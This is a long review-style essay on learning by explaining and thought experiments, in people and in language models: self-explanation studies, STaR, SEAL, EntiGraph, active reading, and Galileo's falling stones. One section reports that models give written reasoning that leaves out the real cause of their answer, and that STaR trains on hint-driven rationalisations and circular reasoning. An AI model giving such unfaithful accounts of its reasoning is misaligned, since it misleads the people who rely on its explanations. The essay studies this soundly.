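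The reviewers also compared learners who explained with learners who received a ready-made explanation, and those who explained did better by 0.35. This counts against the idea that self-explanation works only by supplying content that the material left out, because a teacher's explanation should supply that content at least as well, and better whenever the learner's own would have been wrong. The result fits Lombrozo's idea of accessibility better, since learners who build an explanation have to connect the new material to what they already know, in a form they can use. But the advantage over learners who received no extra explanation was larger, at 0.67, which suggests that a ready-made explanation provides a good part of the benefit.

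Asking learners to explain a concept helped more than asking them to explain their own planning or performance, which had no reliable effect on their test scores. Multiple-choice prompts, where learners picked an explanation from a list, had no reliable effect either, though only two studies used them.

Researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished. The reviewers calculated that it would take 274 unpublished studies that found no effect to bring the average below 0.1. Selective publication therefore probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, but we can't tell from this kind of calculation how much smaller than 0.55 the real figure might be.

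Bethany Rittle-Johnson and colleagues (2017) were more cautious in a meta-analysis of mathematics learning. They found that prompting pupils to explain had a small to moderate benefit on tests straight after the lesson. They found much weaker evidence that the benefit lasts or that prompting helps in ordinary classrooms. Most of the robot and block experiments tested people in the same session, so they show that explaining changes what people can do a few minutes later, but not whether the change lasts.

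### Wrong explanations that help

Learners can benefit from explaining even when their explanations are wrong. Chi and colleagues compared four of the students who explained most with four who explained least. The first four gave 87 explanations each on average, of which 61 were correct, and the other four gave 29, of which 14 were correct. So the keen explainers made about 26 mistaken explanations each, compared with about 15 for the others, and yet all four ended up with a correct picture of how blood circulates. Many of the students who had explained little or only read the text did not. (The keen explainers were also right more often, about 70% of the time compared with about half, so accuracy may well have mattered too.)

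Lombrozo argues that explaining can be valuable as a practice even if the explanations it produces are false. Chi's students may have benefited from noticing where the text contradicted them. In the robot experiments, searching for an explanation seems to have helped by itself. In the second experiment, 60 participants had to explain only two robots, both of which fitted the body rule. Body shape was enough to explain both robots, but 22 of the 60 participants still found the foot rule, compared with 8 of the 60 who thought aloud about the same kinds of robot.

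These explainers had no one to correct them, but they had the sheet with all eight robots, including the two exceptions. In both experiments, people could find evidence that conflicted with a mistaken idea. A false explanation that fits everything the thinker knows is much harder to get rid of. It may still lead to a useful question or comparison, but these results give no reason to think people would correct it on their own.

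### When explaining makes learning worse

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should hinder their learning when a pattern is unreliable. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this by having 240 adults learn to sort ten vehicles into two types. Each vehicle had its own colour, so participants could sort them all correctly by memorising the colours. For half the participants, the types also followed a perfect pattern, with one suited to cold climates and the other to hot ones. For the rest, two of the ten vehicles broke this pattern, and the exceptions could change from round to round. Participants classified each vehicle, found out the right answer, and then either explained it or thought aloud. They stopped after getting a whole round right or completing 15 rounds.

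When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never completed a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers had learned more about the features related to climate and less about the colours, which were the only reliable guide. When the pattern had no exceptions, the explainers were slightly faster than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance.

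A second experiment was about people instead of vehicles. Participants learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality either predicted giving perfectly or did so with exceptions. This time the comparison group expected to explain each person's behaviour later but didn't do so while learning. Explaining again led to more mistakes when there were exceptions, especially on the exceptions, and the gap remained in the fifth and last round.

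Lombrozo describes this as harm from explaining when there is no broad pattern to find. The experiments support a narrower claim, since most of the vehicles and people did fit a pattern. They don't show how explainers would do with pure noise, although Williams and colleagues suggest that explaining chance events could reinforce superstitions and conspiracy theories. Worryingly, the explainers kept making these mistakes even though they found out the right answer every time. Someone working without feedback would have less reason to abandon the pattern, and the same might be true of a language model that trains on its own explanations.

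Prior beliefs can cause a similar problem. When Walker and colleagues made size and colour equally good guides to which blocks would make a machine play music, explaining made five-year-olds rely more on size, probably because they expected big, heavy blocks to work the machine. In another version, colour predicted the music for all eight blocks and size for only six. Children who explained then followed colour an average of 1.22 times out of 2, compared with 1.78 for children who only reported what happened. Williams and Lombrozo (2013) also found that explaining can make adults favour patterns that fit their existing beliefs.

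This may be reasonable, because beliefs about heavy objects draw on a lot of past experience and eight blocks are not much evidence against them. But it means explaining can lead people away from the rule that best fits the evidence in front of them.

Explaining can even affect what people remember having seen. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* reports that, in Pacer and Lombrozo's experiments on aliens' symptoms, people who had committed to a simpler but less likely explanation had distorted memories of what they had observed. This is a particular danger for someone thinking alone, who may have only those memories to check the explanation against.

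### How much of this is thought alone

In nearly all these studies, people were explaining something they had only just read or seen. Chi and colleagues found that about 41% of the eighth-graders' explanations combined the current sentence with an earlier one, and 30% combined it with common sense or background knowledge. According to *The Content of Self-Explanations*, the physics students of 1989 either applied something they had read earlier in the chapter or generalised from the steps of an example. So in both studies, much of the material for the explanations came from the text.

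Whether this counts as a pure case depends partly on when the episode begins. If it begins after the student has read about the septum, the thought that the two sides keep blood from mixing is pure, because the student read nothing new before having it. But the test scores reflect a couple of hours of switching between reading and explaining, and later sentences could confirm or contradict what a student had said, so those gains don't come from thought alone.

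The robot experiments have a different limitation. Everyone had the same sheet to look at, but explainers may have looked at it differently, for instance by going back to compare the feet. People can learn from comparing examples even without explaining them, and here the comparison would have involved new observations. In a stricter test, experimenters would take the sheet away before asking anyone to explain.

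Some of the studies in the 2018 meta-analysis came closer to this, because they asked for explanations only after people had studied the material. These studies also showed a benefit on average, and the reviewers found no reliable difference between them and studies that prompted people while they were studying. But some learners in these studies may have had the material available when they explained it.

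### The illusion of explanatory depth

Some of the evidence closest to a pure case of learning by thinking concerns how well people think they understand things. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their new ratings were lower, although nobody had shown them a diagram or pointed out a mistake. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

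The illusion was far stronger for devices than for facts (such as the names of capital cities), procedures or the plots of films, which suggests that people weren't simply becoming more modest because someone tested them. People who can't name a capital usually realize it at once, but they can easily mistake knowing what a lock does, or being able to picture it, for knowing how it works.

The request to write out every step might also have told people what the researchers meant by "understand", which would be outside information. Rozenblit and Keil tried to prevent this by showing participants beforehand what different levels of knowledge looked like. If that worked, the participants learned something true about themselves just by trying to explain. They didn't need an answer key, because getting stuck was evidence of a gap in their understanding.

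## Language models trained on explanations they wrote

Writing an explanation doesn't change a language model's weights, so training includes something like self-explanation only if developers fine-tune the model on what it wrote. The content of the explanation then matters more than it does for people, because a person can forget a bad explanation, but fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce every sentence in the training text, whether or not it is true.

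### Two forerunners

Programs learned from their own explanations long before language models existed. Computer scientists set out a method called explanation-based learning in the mid-1980s, most influentially in 1986. A program using this method had general rules about a subject and a single labelled example. In a standard illustration, the example is a red cup that belongs to Edgar. The program uses its rules to prove that the object is a cup because it is light and has a handle, so a person can lift it; it has a flat base, so it stands; and it is open at the top, so it holds a drink. The program then keeps the features that the proof used and drops the others, such as the colour and the owner, which gives it a quick test for cups.

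The test follows from rules the program already had, so the program made its knowledge easier to use without adding to it, like the learner who wrote out a second table for the ring. The method also needed correct rules, which people had to write by hand.

Later researchers dropped the rules and trained agents to predict explanations. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents by trial and error to pick the odd one out among four objects, for instance the only green one. Some agents also had to predict sentences that described the objects or explained why a choice was right or wrong. These agents chose correctly over 90% of the time in both a flat and a three-dimensional world. Agents trained without explanations learned only part of the task in the flat world and stayed near chance in the three-dimensional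 one. It didn't help to give agents the sentences to read without having to predict them, or to have them predict sentences unrelated to the current objects.

In another version, the target stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents without explanations relied on colour. Agents whose explanations mentioned only one feature relied on that feature more than 85% of the time when the three features later stopped occurring together. The researchers' software wrote these explanations, which contained information that the rewards lacked, so the agents were learning from testimony. In that respect, the result differs from the similar-looking one in which explaining drew people's attention from the robots' bodies to their feet.

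### STaR and the answer shown as a hint

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a language model write the explanations. Their method needs a large set of questions with an answer key and about ten examples of written-out reasoning. Each round goes like this:

1. The model reads the examples and a new question, then writes its own reasoning and an answer.
2. If the answer matches the key, the researchers keep the reasoning.
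3. If it doesn't, they show the model the right answer as a hint and ask again for reasoning. They keep this reasoning if it ends in the right answer.
4. They delete the hint, so the text reads as if the model had found the answer unaided.
5. They fine-tune the original model on the reasoning they kept, and use the result to start the next round.

Zelikman's group calls the third step rationalisation. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as the correct answer. The model writes that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout, and that a cart makes the most sense of the choices. Without this step the loop eventually stalls, because the model learns only from questions it can already answer.

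The hint makes this step resemble the robot studies, where people also knew the answer before they explained it, since every robot came with its label. The first two steps are closer to practice with feedback.

The researchers tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, using five-option questions about everyday life. GPT-J got 36.6% right when it reasoned without extra training, and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times as large, fine-tuned on answers alone, got 73.0%. On addition, STaR reached 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for training on answers alone. Hints made little difference on school word problems, where STaR got 10.7% with them and 10.1% without, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone. Current models do far better on such problems, but the comparisons between training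 methods are still informative.

The reasoning clearly helped beyond the answers alone, because the model trained on bare answers had seen every answer in the key and still did worse. It is less clear what the STaR model learned, because it wrote out its reasoning during the test while the other model answered at once. Some of the gain may come from those extra steps rather than from the training. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving explainers and non-explainers the same test under the same conditions.

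### Studying a text by rewriting it

A student who explains a textbook line by line has no answer key to check against. The nearest counterpart among language models is a model that reads a document, writes something about it and trains on what it wrote.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, ran an experiment much like the eighth-grade one on a model with seven billion weights. The model read a short passage and listed several of its implications. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the passage and the list, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. The model got 32.7% right before fine-tuning, 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone, and 39.7% after fine-tuning on the passage and its own implications.

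Their full system, SEAL, also trains the model to write better lists. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five lists. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on each list, tested the copies on reference questions, and then trained the model to write more like the best list. After two rounds, accuracy was 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from training on implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The lists had become more detailed and broke each passage into simpler facts. But as the model learned one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

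For larger collections of text, the training material needs more variety than a list of implications provides. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the important people, places and ideas in each document, then write about how two or three of them at a time are related in that document. GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens this way, about 350 times the length of the originals. They trained Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on this text and gave it 4,609 four-option questions about the originals, which it could not consult while answering.

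With EntiGraph, the model's accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the books themselves made it slightly worse. Training on paraphrases of the books helped less than EntiGraph, and the benefit grew more slowly as the researchers added text. Searching the books for relevant passages and putting these in the context raised the original model's accuracy to 60.4%, so EntiGraph provided about 80% of the gain from retrieval.

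GPT-4 Turbo might only have passed on what it already knew. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, a doctoral thesis that builds on this work, tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write the text instead, a model about as capable as the one trained on it. Accuracy was lower at every amount of text, but it kept rising at the same rate. After 334 million tokens, it exceeded the 51.3% that GPT-4 Turbo scored without the books. Using a stronger model to write the text therefore helps, but it doesn't explain the whole effect.

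Yang and colleagues explain the effect with a mathematical model much like the ring of names. Suppose the documents mention V things, and directly relate any one to any other with probability λ/V, so that each has about λ direct links. A learner memorises only the pairs it reads. The writer repeatedly picks two things at random, x and y, and looks for a chain of stated links leading from x to y. If there is one, it writes down how x relates to y and to everything in between, and the learner memorises that too. With many things and λ greater than 1, the share of pairs the learner knows approaches

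λ/V + (1 − ρ)²,

where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1)). For 1,000 things and λ = 2, the documents state only 0.2% of the pairs, but the learner ends up knowing about 64%. No chain connects the other 36%, so no amount of rewriting will supply them. The model predicts that accuracy will rise quickly, then more slowly, and then level off. Its formula fits the measured scores well, although a formula this flexible could fit many smooth curves.

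### Letting the model choose how to study

EntiGraph uses the same instructions for every document. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes a variant of SEAL in which the model writes its own instructions for turning a passage into training text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), the model first suggests ways to study a particular document, such as putting events on a timeline, quizzing itself or drawing an analogy, and then applies each of them to produce a new text.

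Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about four billion words from each method of generating text, so active reading's better results didn't come just from having more text. They tested the model on obscure facts from Wikipedia and on questions about companies' financial reports. Some of the finance questions only required finding a piece of information, but the full set also included questions that required numerical and logical reasoning.

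| What the model trained on | Wikipedia facts | Finance, finding information | Finance, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active reading | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| No extra training, but with the document in context | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

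In another version, telling the model what kind of test to expect raised its score on the Wikipedia facts to 66.3% but lowered both finance scores slightly.

Lin and colleagues checked 100 of the Wikipedia questions and found that the generated questions and answers covered the correct answer most often, but the model learned less from them than from active reading. The texts from active reading were more varied, which is probably why they worked better. This fits Lombrozo's idea of accessibility, since all the methods drew on the same documents and differed mainly in how they presented the information.

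The method gets harder to use as the collection grows. When the researchers added 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, the model recalled less of the original set until they raised the learning rate and mixed in much more ordinary training text. They then applied active reading to all of Wikipedia, which raised the model's score on a wider set of obscure facts from 7.3% to 23.5%. In *EVE* (2026), other researchers used the method to write training documents for a model that specialises in Earth observation.

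Another approach is to fill in what a text leaves unsaid. The eighth-graders did this when they worked out the purpose of parts of the heart that their text only described. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote the thinking that might lie behind existing texts, and another model trained on the texts and thoughts together. After a small amount of initial supervision, a model could also infer these thoughts for itself. Training on them improved the thoughts it wrote next, so it could continue without further supervision.

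The most relevant result from 2026 is probably one in Yang's thesis, because it involves no outside teacher. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a model trained on a fixed collection of documents learns to write new ones based on them, such as a tutorial based on a research paper or a critical essay about a novel. Developers then train a model on both the originals and the new documents. With the same amount of computing, this model predicted text better than one trained repeatedly on the originals alone. At best, it closed 60% of the gap between that model and one with an unlimited supply of fresh documents.

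### What each method takes from outside

| Method | Who writes the explanations | What else comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-based learning | The program | Hand-written rules and a labelled example |
| Lampinen's agents | The researchers' software | Rewards |
| STaR | The model | An answer key and about ten examples of reasoning |
| SEAL | The model | Passages, and reference questions with answers |
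| EntiGraph | GPT-4 Turbo, or a model similar to the learner | Source documents |
| Active reading | Usually a model of the learner's size | Source documents, and in one version a description of the test |
| Latent thoughts | GPT-4o-mini, or the model itself | Source texts and some initial supervision |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | A model trained on the same documents | The original documents |

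None of these is a pure case of learning by thinking. STaR and SEAL check results against outside answers. The other methods for language models can work without an answer key, but the model writes from a source document, which can supply information that its weights didn't hold before training.

This is why it matters how much a model learns from the documents alone. Rereading them supplies the same information as rewriting them, so the difference between the two measures what rewriting adds, as it did when eighth-graders who explained a text were compared with those who reread it. EntiGraph's comparison has the same weakness as that experiment, because the model that learned from rewritten text trained on far more text. Active reading is better evidence because it beat paraphrases and generated questions with a similar amount of text.

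Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining comes closest to the pure case of learning by thinking if we count the episode as starting after the model has read its documents. But a model doesn't retain everything it reads, so putting a document back into its context can supply details it didn't retain the first time. In a stricter test, as with the robot experiments, researchers would first take the documents away, then ask the model to explain what it remembers and train it on those explanations without filtering them.

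### Do models benefit in the same way as people?

People learn more from explanations they produce than from ready-made ones. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with active reading. An 8-billion-weight model scored 66.3% after training on text from a model of its own size, and 62.3% after training on text from a 70-billion-weight model. The larger model scored 77.1% with text from a model of its own size, and 71.5% with text from the smaller one. They suggest that a model learns best from text close to what it already understands.

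But this isn't a general rule. EntiGraph worked better with GPT-4 Turbo as the writer. In Zweiger and colleagues' experiment, the model did worse with its own implications than with GPT-4.1's until SEAL trained it to write them. But when it learned 200 passages together, the implications it wrote without that training were slightly better than GPT-4.1's (41.0% compared with 39.4%).

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) offers a possible reason why an explanation's fit can matter as much as its quality. A small model attempted mathematics problems, then trained to match the predictions it would make after reading some help. In one condition the help was a complete reference solution. In another it was a critique from a larger model that had seen the reference solution. The critique repeated the small model's correct steps word for word and changed only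 the wrong ones. The small model later got 30.6% of its attempts right after training with the reference solution and 35.8% after training with the critique, compared with 19.7% when it trained only on whether its answers were right. Training with the reference solution had discouraged even correct steps, because the solution worded them differently. The size of the critique's advantage is uncertain, because the test had only 30 problems and the researchers used those same problems to choose the best stage of training.

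Lombrozo reports that explaining helps people most with problems that go beyond the material. The models that studied documents show little sign of this. On the finance questions, active reading beat paraphrasing by 22 percentage points when the model only had to find information, and by 9 points on the full set. Its score was about one and a half times as high in both cases, so even the relative benefit was no greater on the full set, which was harder. With the document in context, the model did much better on both sets. STaR gives some evidence that explaining can help models go beyond what they studied. When the researchers extended its training to longer sums, the model could also solve many sums with nine and ten digits, which it had never practised.

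False explanations seem to affect people and models quite differently. The thesis reports a check of 150 sentences generated by Yang and colleagues' method. About half were matters of opinion, and the books supported 94% of the rest, so the results show only that the model could learn despite some errors. Zelikman and colleagues found that errors in reasoning were harmful. When they made the model's answers more random to collect more correct ones, it more often reached correct answers by bad reasoning. Training on this reasoning consistently produced worse models, and on addition the written steps became nonsense.

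The eighth-graders could check a wrong explanation against the text, but ordinary fine-tuning includes no such check. If the developers keep a wrong explanation, the model learns to repeat it, and if they discard it, the attempt doesn't change the weights. In Kara and Ersoy's experiment, the model benefited from its wrong steps, but only because a critic found and replaced them.

Trying to explain zippers and locks made people more realistic about what they understood. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR, by contrast, tends to harm a model's calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. This may be because STaR discards failed attempts, so the model trains only on reasoning that ends in the right answer.

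### Explanations that leave out the real cause

An explanation can also be wrong about why someone gave an answer. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the researchers asked why, no shopper mentioned the position of the stockings, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

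Miles Turpin and colleagues found something similar in language models in 2023. They arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A on the next question, and they justified that choice in their written reasoning without mentioning the pattern.

STaR deliberately produces explanations of this kind. When the model gets a hint, the hint largely determines its answer, but the researchers then delete the hint and present the reasoning as how the model reached the answer. This need not be a problem, because the argument for the grocery cart is reasonable however the model arrived at it, and learning to write such arguments may help the model answer similar questions without a hint. Cushman defends human rationalisation on much the same grounds. The improvement from 68.8% to 72.5% suggests that training on these explanations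 sometimes helps.

Learning from an explanation works only if its argument is sound, and comparing the answer with a key doesn't test that. Zelikman and colleagues describe correct answers with circular reasoning. The model would say that the answer must have a certain property, then assert without explanation that its chosen option had it. Guessing gets a five-option question right one time in five, and a yes-or-no question half the time, so a good deal of empty reasoning can get through a filter that checks only the answer. A model that trains on it may learn to write something that looks like reasoning before an answer it reaches in some other way. Its accuracy could still improve, which would make the problem easy to miss.

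Asking people to judge the reasoning doesn't solve this. In a small study by Zelikman and colleagues, 20 online workers ranked explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly. They were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to ones written by people. The researchers attributed this partly to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people. The rankings also measure only how convincing an explanation is, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were presumably convinced by their own. A more direct test is to change a step in the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If changing the steps never changes the answer, the model probably didn't get its answer from them, and training on them may teach it little more than how to write convincing explanations.

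## Thought experiments and the discovery of contradictory beliefs

People who think alone have no correct answers to check their beliefs against, but they sometimes discover that two of those beliefs can't both be true. One way to discover this is through a thought experiment, in which the thinker imagines a situation, judges what would happen in it, and uses that judgment to test or revise a belief.

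### Galileo's falling stones

The standard example is Galileo's argument against Aristotle, who held that bodies in the same medium fall at speeds proportional to their weights. Fowler, in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*, reproduces the passage from *Two New Sciences*, a dialogue that Galileo published in 1638. The argument has four premises:

1. In a given medium, every falling body has a natural speed, which only an added push or resistance can change.
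2. Of two stones made of the same material, the heavier falls faster.
3. When someone joins a fast stone to a slow one, the slow stone holds the fast one back and the fast one hurries the slow one along, so the pair falls at a speed in between.
4. Two stones tied together make a heavier stone than either was alone.

Suppose the large stone falls at a speed of 8 and the small one at 4. Premise 3 implies that the pair falls at less than 8. Premises 2 and 4 imply that it falls at more than 8, and at 12 if speed is strictly proportional to weight. It can't do both, so at least one premise is false. Galileo gave up premise 2 and concluded that large and small stones of the same material fall at the same speed.

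The contradiction comes from treating speed as proportional to weight, even though the two combine differently. When bodies are joined, their weights add up, but according to premise 3 their speeds average out.

### Ways out for an Aristotelian

The contradiction shows that at least one premise is false, but logic alone doesn't settle which. This matters because a large stone really does fall slightly faster through air than a small one. Galileo admitted that a hundred-pound ball dropped from 100 cubits would beat a one-pound ball by two finger-breadths, but he told his opponents not to hide Aristotle's error of 99 cubits behind Galileo's error of two fingers.

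In *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, El Skaf (2018) explains the two-finger gap. A small ball has more surface for its weight, so the air slows it more. Heavier balls therefore do fall faster in air, though nowhere near in proportion to their weight, and one of the other premises has to fail. Which one fails depends on how the balls are joined. Two lead balls tied side by side end up falling at a speed between their separate speeds, as premise 3 requires. If they are melted into a single ball, it has less surface than the two had together and falls faster than either.

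An Aristotelian could therefore say that tied balls are still two bodies, so the rule about heavier bodies doesn't apply to the pair, and that melted balls are one body, so nothing is left to hold anything back. Galileo couldn't reply that he was ignoring the air, because the passage belongs to a debate about whether a vacuum is possible, which Aristotelians denied. El Skaf thinks Galileo was entitled to neglect such a small effect, since he explained it later in the book. But someone who gives this reply about the balls can keep even Aristotle's strict proportion without contradiction, and it takes an observation, the gap of two finger-breadths, to rule the proportion out.

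The argument also proves less than people often think. Galileo had already used it in an unpublished manuscript of about 1590, as a step towards a different theory, that bodies in a vacuum fall at speeds proportional to their specific weight (the weight of a given volume of the material). Gold would then fall faster than lead. The argument can't refute this theory, because joining gold to lead makes a body whose specific weight lies between the two, so its speed would also lie between theirs, as premise 3 requires.

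By 1638 Galileo had dropped the earlier theory, and he needed observations to argue for the new one. In mercury, gold sinks while other metals float, but after falling 100 cubits through air, a gold ball is less than four fingers ahead of a copper one. He inferred that the difference in speed would probably vanish in a vacuum.

### Where the conclusion comes from

Philosophers disagree about how an imagined experiment can teach anyone about the real world. The most deflationary answer, which Norton (2004) gives in *On Thought Experiments*, is that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. On this view, people gain the knowledge by reasoning, deductively or inductively, from stated or unstated premises that ultimately come from experience. Norton reports that he has yet to find a scientific thought experiment he can't rewrite as an argument.

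He also argues that because thought experiments can go wrong, people who rely on them need a way to tell good ones from bad ones by examining the thought experiment itself, not its author's reputation. Good ones must therefore share a recognisable form that stays the same when the details change. Logic, in a broad sense, is the study of forms that preserve truth or make it probable.

Tamar Gendler disagrees in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), where she argues that reasoning about an imaginary scenario can justify conclusions that a straightforward argument from the same initial information would not. On her view, people know a great deal about the physical world that they can't use as a premise because they have never put it into words. Imagining a particular case lets them use this knowledge. For example, someone who pictures two stones tied together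 with string may assume that tightening the knot won't change how fast they fall, without ever having thought of this as a principle. That would explain why most readers think the distinction between tied and melted balls is a dodge. But the distinction does make a small difference in air, so unspoken knowledge can be slightly wrong too.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), James Robert Brown holds that a few special thought experiments give direct, though fallible, insight into laws of nature, which he takes to be relations between abstract entities. Galileo's is his favourite case because it seems to destroy the old theory and establish the new one at the same time. Norton objects that nobody can tell when such insight has failed, because nobody has even a rough account of how it works. Brown replies that eyesight sometimes errs too, and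 people can trust it with only a rudimentary understanding of how it works. The history of the falling stones is more awkward for him, because if the thought experiment revealed that all bodies fall equally fast in a vacuum, it is odd that Galileo could combine it with a theory in which they don't.

Two earlier accounts come from the physicist Ernst Mach and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Mach thought that people pick up "instinctive knowledge" from experience and that thought experiments draw on it. One of his favourite examples was a chain draped over a wedge with two frictionless slopes. It is hard to say whether the chain will slide. But if someone imagines adding links underneath to close it into a loop, it becomes obvious that it won't, because if it slid at all it would go round for ever, and everyone knows that chains don't do that. Kuhn was more interested in the thinker's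 concepts. He argued that a thought experiment can, without supplying any new data, reveal a conflict between nature and what people expect of it and suggest how to revise the expectation.

Norton could accept most of this, since instinctive knowledge can serve as an unstated premise. But he disputes the idea that imagining a scenario adds further justification for what people conclude from it.

### Thought experiments that point the wrong way

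A thought experiment misled the Roman poet Lucretius because he could picture only two possibilities, that space has an edge or that it is endless. He imagined someone throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, that wasn't the edge. If it bounces back, something beyond the supposed edge must have stopped it, and that something is also in space. Lucretius concluded that space is infinite. But a space can be finite and have no edge. An ant walking round a circle never reaches the end of it, though the circle has a definite length, and the universe might be a three-dimensional version of the same thing.

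Norton describes a case in which the contradiction is genuine but people blame the wrong belief. Someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot that the rod fits exactly. In space, the rod then drifts at an angle towards the slot, parallel to it. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in their direction of motion. Seen from the plate, the rod is moving, so it is shorter than the slot and slips through. Seen from the rod, the slot is moving, so the slot is shorter and the rod can't get through. Both views describe the same event, so one of them must be wrong.

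Einstein was already arguing in 1911 against the tempting conclusion that moving objects don't really shrink. The mistake is instead to assume that the rod and the slot are parallel from both points of view. If they are parallel as seen from the plate, they are at an angle as seen from the rod, and the longer rod passes through the tilted slot. Few people notice the assumption because it seems too obvious to state.

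Norton concludes that a contradiction doesn't show which belief is false. Which belief people reject depends largely on the argument's setup and on what they would like to keep. He grants Gendler's point that argument alone can't settle which belief to reject, but sees no sign that thought experiments do any better.

### Three ways of reducing thinking to argument

Lombrozo separates three questions that tend to run together in this debate, and asks them about every kind of learning by thinking.

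The question of formal reduction is whether some argument, with suitable premises and rules, leads to the same conclusion as the thought experiment. She answers yes, and she uses "argument" so broadly that any other answer would be surprising. Even an unconscious preference for simple explanations can count as a premise.

If a thought experiment were psychologically reducible to an argument, the same person in the same circumstances could have reached its conclusion by explicit argument. Lombrozo thinks people often couldn't, because they can't name some of the preferences that guide them.

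Epistemic reduction would mean that the conclusion is only as well justified as the matching argument. Lombrozo rejects this too, though more tentatively. She points to Kevin Kelly's proof that, under certain assumptions, someone who always favours the simplest hypothesis not yet ruled out will reach the truth with fewer changes of mind. This can hold even if simple hypotheses are no more likely to be true, and even if most of the ones adopted along the way are false. Lombrozo suggests judging a way of thinking by the beliefs it eventually leads to.

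Her first answer agrees with Norton and her second with Gendler. Her third seems to address a slightly different question. Norton asks whether a particular conclusion deserves belief today, and a habit can serve people well over a lifetime without settling that, so both could be right. Norton's question is the urgent one for someone who has just found a contradiction. Kelly's result helps little here, because it assumes that new evidence will keep arriving to correct false hypotheses.

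### Do people notice their own contradictions?

Experiments on this are rare. In *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, Bascandziev (2020) asked 575 American adults to imagine situations involving force and motion. In one, a mechanical claw on the ceiling of a steadily moving train lets go of a ball. The ball lands directly below the claw, but many people say it will land farther back, as if it lost its forward motion when released.

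Participants answered four questions of this kind, then four others about what they would feel in a moving vehicle or on the spinning Earth. One asked whether someone standing at the equator, where the ground moves east at about 1,000 miles per hour, would feel pushed backwards. Participants then answered the first four questions again, without being told whether any of their answers were right.

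People got 2.32 of the first four questions right on average, and 3.29 of the questions about their own bodies. They were also more confident about the second set. So many of them were applying correct physics to themselves and incorrect physics to the ball. Bascandziev divided them into three groups to see what would make them revise their answers about the ball:

| What participants received besides the questions | Right before, out of 4 | Right after | Effect size (η²) |
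|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.37 | 2.43 | 0.001 |
| A warning to consider how their answers related | 2.35 | 2.75 | 0.04 |
| A statement of what followed from the new questions | 2.23 | 2.61 | 0.03 |

The group without a prompt didn't improve measurably. The other two did, but not by much: about 0.4 of a question, or a little over a quarter of the standard deviation of the first scores. (An η² of 0.04 means that the change accounts for roughly 4% of the relevant variation.)

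The prompts also gave participants a good deal of information. Before the new questions, Bascandziev told the warned group that these would improve their understanding of the problems they had just done, and asked whether they would have answered those problems differently had they known the new answers. This linked the two sets and hinted at which to trust. The third group read that if they jumped, the floor of the vehicle wouldn't slip away beneath them, and that if they fell from a cliff, they would lose no speed relative to the ground. This nearly gives the answer, so it is testimony. Even so, only 74% agreed with it, and the group then got only 65% of the questions right.

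Bascandziev doubts that people were just giving the answers they thought he wanted. The group without a prompt also saw the same questions twice, which might have suggested that they should change their answers, but they didn't. People who didn't understand the connection could also have changed their answers in either direction. This reasoning isn't fully convincing for the warned group, because the warning favoured the new answers. A group that received a similar warning without the new questions would have helped to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the questions.

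The group in the study that came closest to a pure case of learning by thinking therefore showed no change. These people knew the correct physics and had just used it, but still didn't apply it to the ball. In Lombrozo's terms, they had the information, but it wasn't accessible to the process that required it.

Bascandziev's follow-up, *Thought Experiments as an Error Detection and Correction Tool* (2024), extended the design to 1,149 participants in two experiments. Thought experiments again revealed inconsistencies, and how far people revised their beliefs depended on how much they reasoned about the results and related them to one another. Whether people imagined forces on their own bodies or on other objects affected both their answers and whether those answers led them to revise their beliefs.

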